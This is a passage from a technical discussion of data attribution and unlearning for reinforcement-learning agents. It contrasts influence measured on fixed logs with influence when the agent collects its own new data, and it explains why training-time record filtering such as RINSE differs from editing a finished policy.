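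*D'BEAST* addresses what an agent would have learned from the same log without certain updates, so the later data stay fixed. *RL-IF* defines its leave-one-out effect by keeping the history fixed only up to the chosen experience, then letting the changed agent collect its own data. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows that these are different questions and that answering one may not answer the other.

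For example, suppose an agent chooses between two routes and expects 6 points from route A and 5 from route B. After each trip, it replaces its estimate for that route with the points it received. On the first trip it takes A and, by bad luck, gets only 3. It therefore tries B on the second trip, gets 9, and prefers B from then on.

If we delete the first trip but keep the second in the log, the estimates are 6 for A and 9 for B. The agent still prefers B, so the first trip seems to have had no effect. But if the agent chooses its second trip again without having made the first, it takes A. If that trip gets a more normal 5.5, the agent still expects only 5 from B, so it keeps taking A and never discovers that B is better. The unlucky first trip was valuable because it led the agent to try B.

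Rege proves that an experience's influence computed on a fixed log can have the opposite sign from its influence when the learner's later data can change. An experience may seem to have made the final policy worse when the log is held fixed, even though it made the policy better by changing what the learner tried next.

Replaying a fixed log, as the driving study did, may instead exaggerate how much depends on any single record. Removing the accidents from the log made the car drive far worse. But if the car had kept learning without one of those accidents, it would probably have had a similar one and learned to avoid it then.

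More detailed replay does not solve the problem in general. Rege considers an observer who knows the probability of every possible later log and how the changed learner would respond to each one. Even this knowledge is not enough, because it does not include how a change in the learner would alter the probabilities of the logs.

The second question does have an answer from logged data if the learner affects the world only through its actions and the observer knows the probabilities of those actions. The observer can then give each recorded continuation a weight equal to

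(its probability under the changed policy) / (its probability under the original policy)

provided that the changed agent never does anything that the original would not have done. Most simulated robots meet the first condition, because the simulator responds to the robot's movements and not to its weights. But the ratio is a product over all the later steps. If the changed policy makes each of 100 recorded actions just 10% more probable, that continuation counts nearly 14,000 times as much as before, and a few such cases can dominate the estimate.

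Rege also proves that, in a simple two-choice problem, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy never becomes nearly certain of its choice. This fits the experiments on RL-IF, where the sampling effect mattered in FrozenLake but hardly mattered for the two robots, which were trained with much smaller step sizes.

Retraining an online agent involves collecting new data, so the natural reference for untraining is an agent retrained that way. Such an agent may have nearly the same experience again. A delivery robot retrained without its records of one staircase might fall down the same stairs, so an operator who wants those records gone for good also has to keep the robot away from that staircase.

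### Why better training is not a way to edit a finished policy

IIF and RINSE both show that deleting chosen records can improve an agent. Both delete records during training, by going back at most five rounds and retraining from saved weights. Neither removes anything from a finished policy, which is what methods for making trained agents forget an environment or a recorded run attempt to do.

Applying RINSE to a finished policy would mean going back much further than five rounds, which is only 1% of the 500 rounds for which Liu and colleagues trained Ant. They found that the benefit of looking further ahead levelled off at about five rounds, and that longer periods sometimes gave slightly worse results. RINSE retrains on data that the original policies collected, and this data fits the new policy less well as it diverges from them. An operator would also need the data and weights from every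 round since the experience occurred, and PPO normally discards both.

A higher return also does not show that a behaviour has been removed. An agent may improve simply because it has trained on fewer records with wrong advantage estimates. Neither study compares its filtered agents with agents trained without a chosen forget set, or checks whether a particular behaviour has gone. In the toxicity experiments, the reward already discouraged the unwanted behaviour, so filtering sped up a change that PPO was already producing.

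The reward encouraged many of the behaviours that a developer might want to remove. If PPO trained a model on the reward signal behind OpenAI's goblins, answers with goblins would tend to score as helpful under the return target, so filtering by that target would keep them. The action target would be a better choice because it can identify the records that made a particular answer more probable. Hu and colleagues used it to explain how a habit developed but did not test whether deleting those records prevents the habit.

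In principle, RL-IF could be used to edit the weights directly. Its Δ is an estimate of how the final weights would differ without a record, so adding Δ to those weights would be the counterpart of the Newton step for a linear classifier. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and their backward pass calculates each record's effect on the target without calculating Δ. Correlations of about 0.2 after two rounds of training were enough for filtering, but they give little reason to expect an accurate edit after hundreds of rounds.
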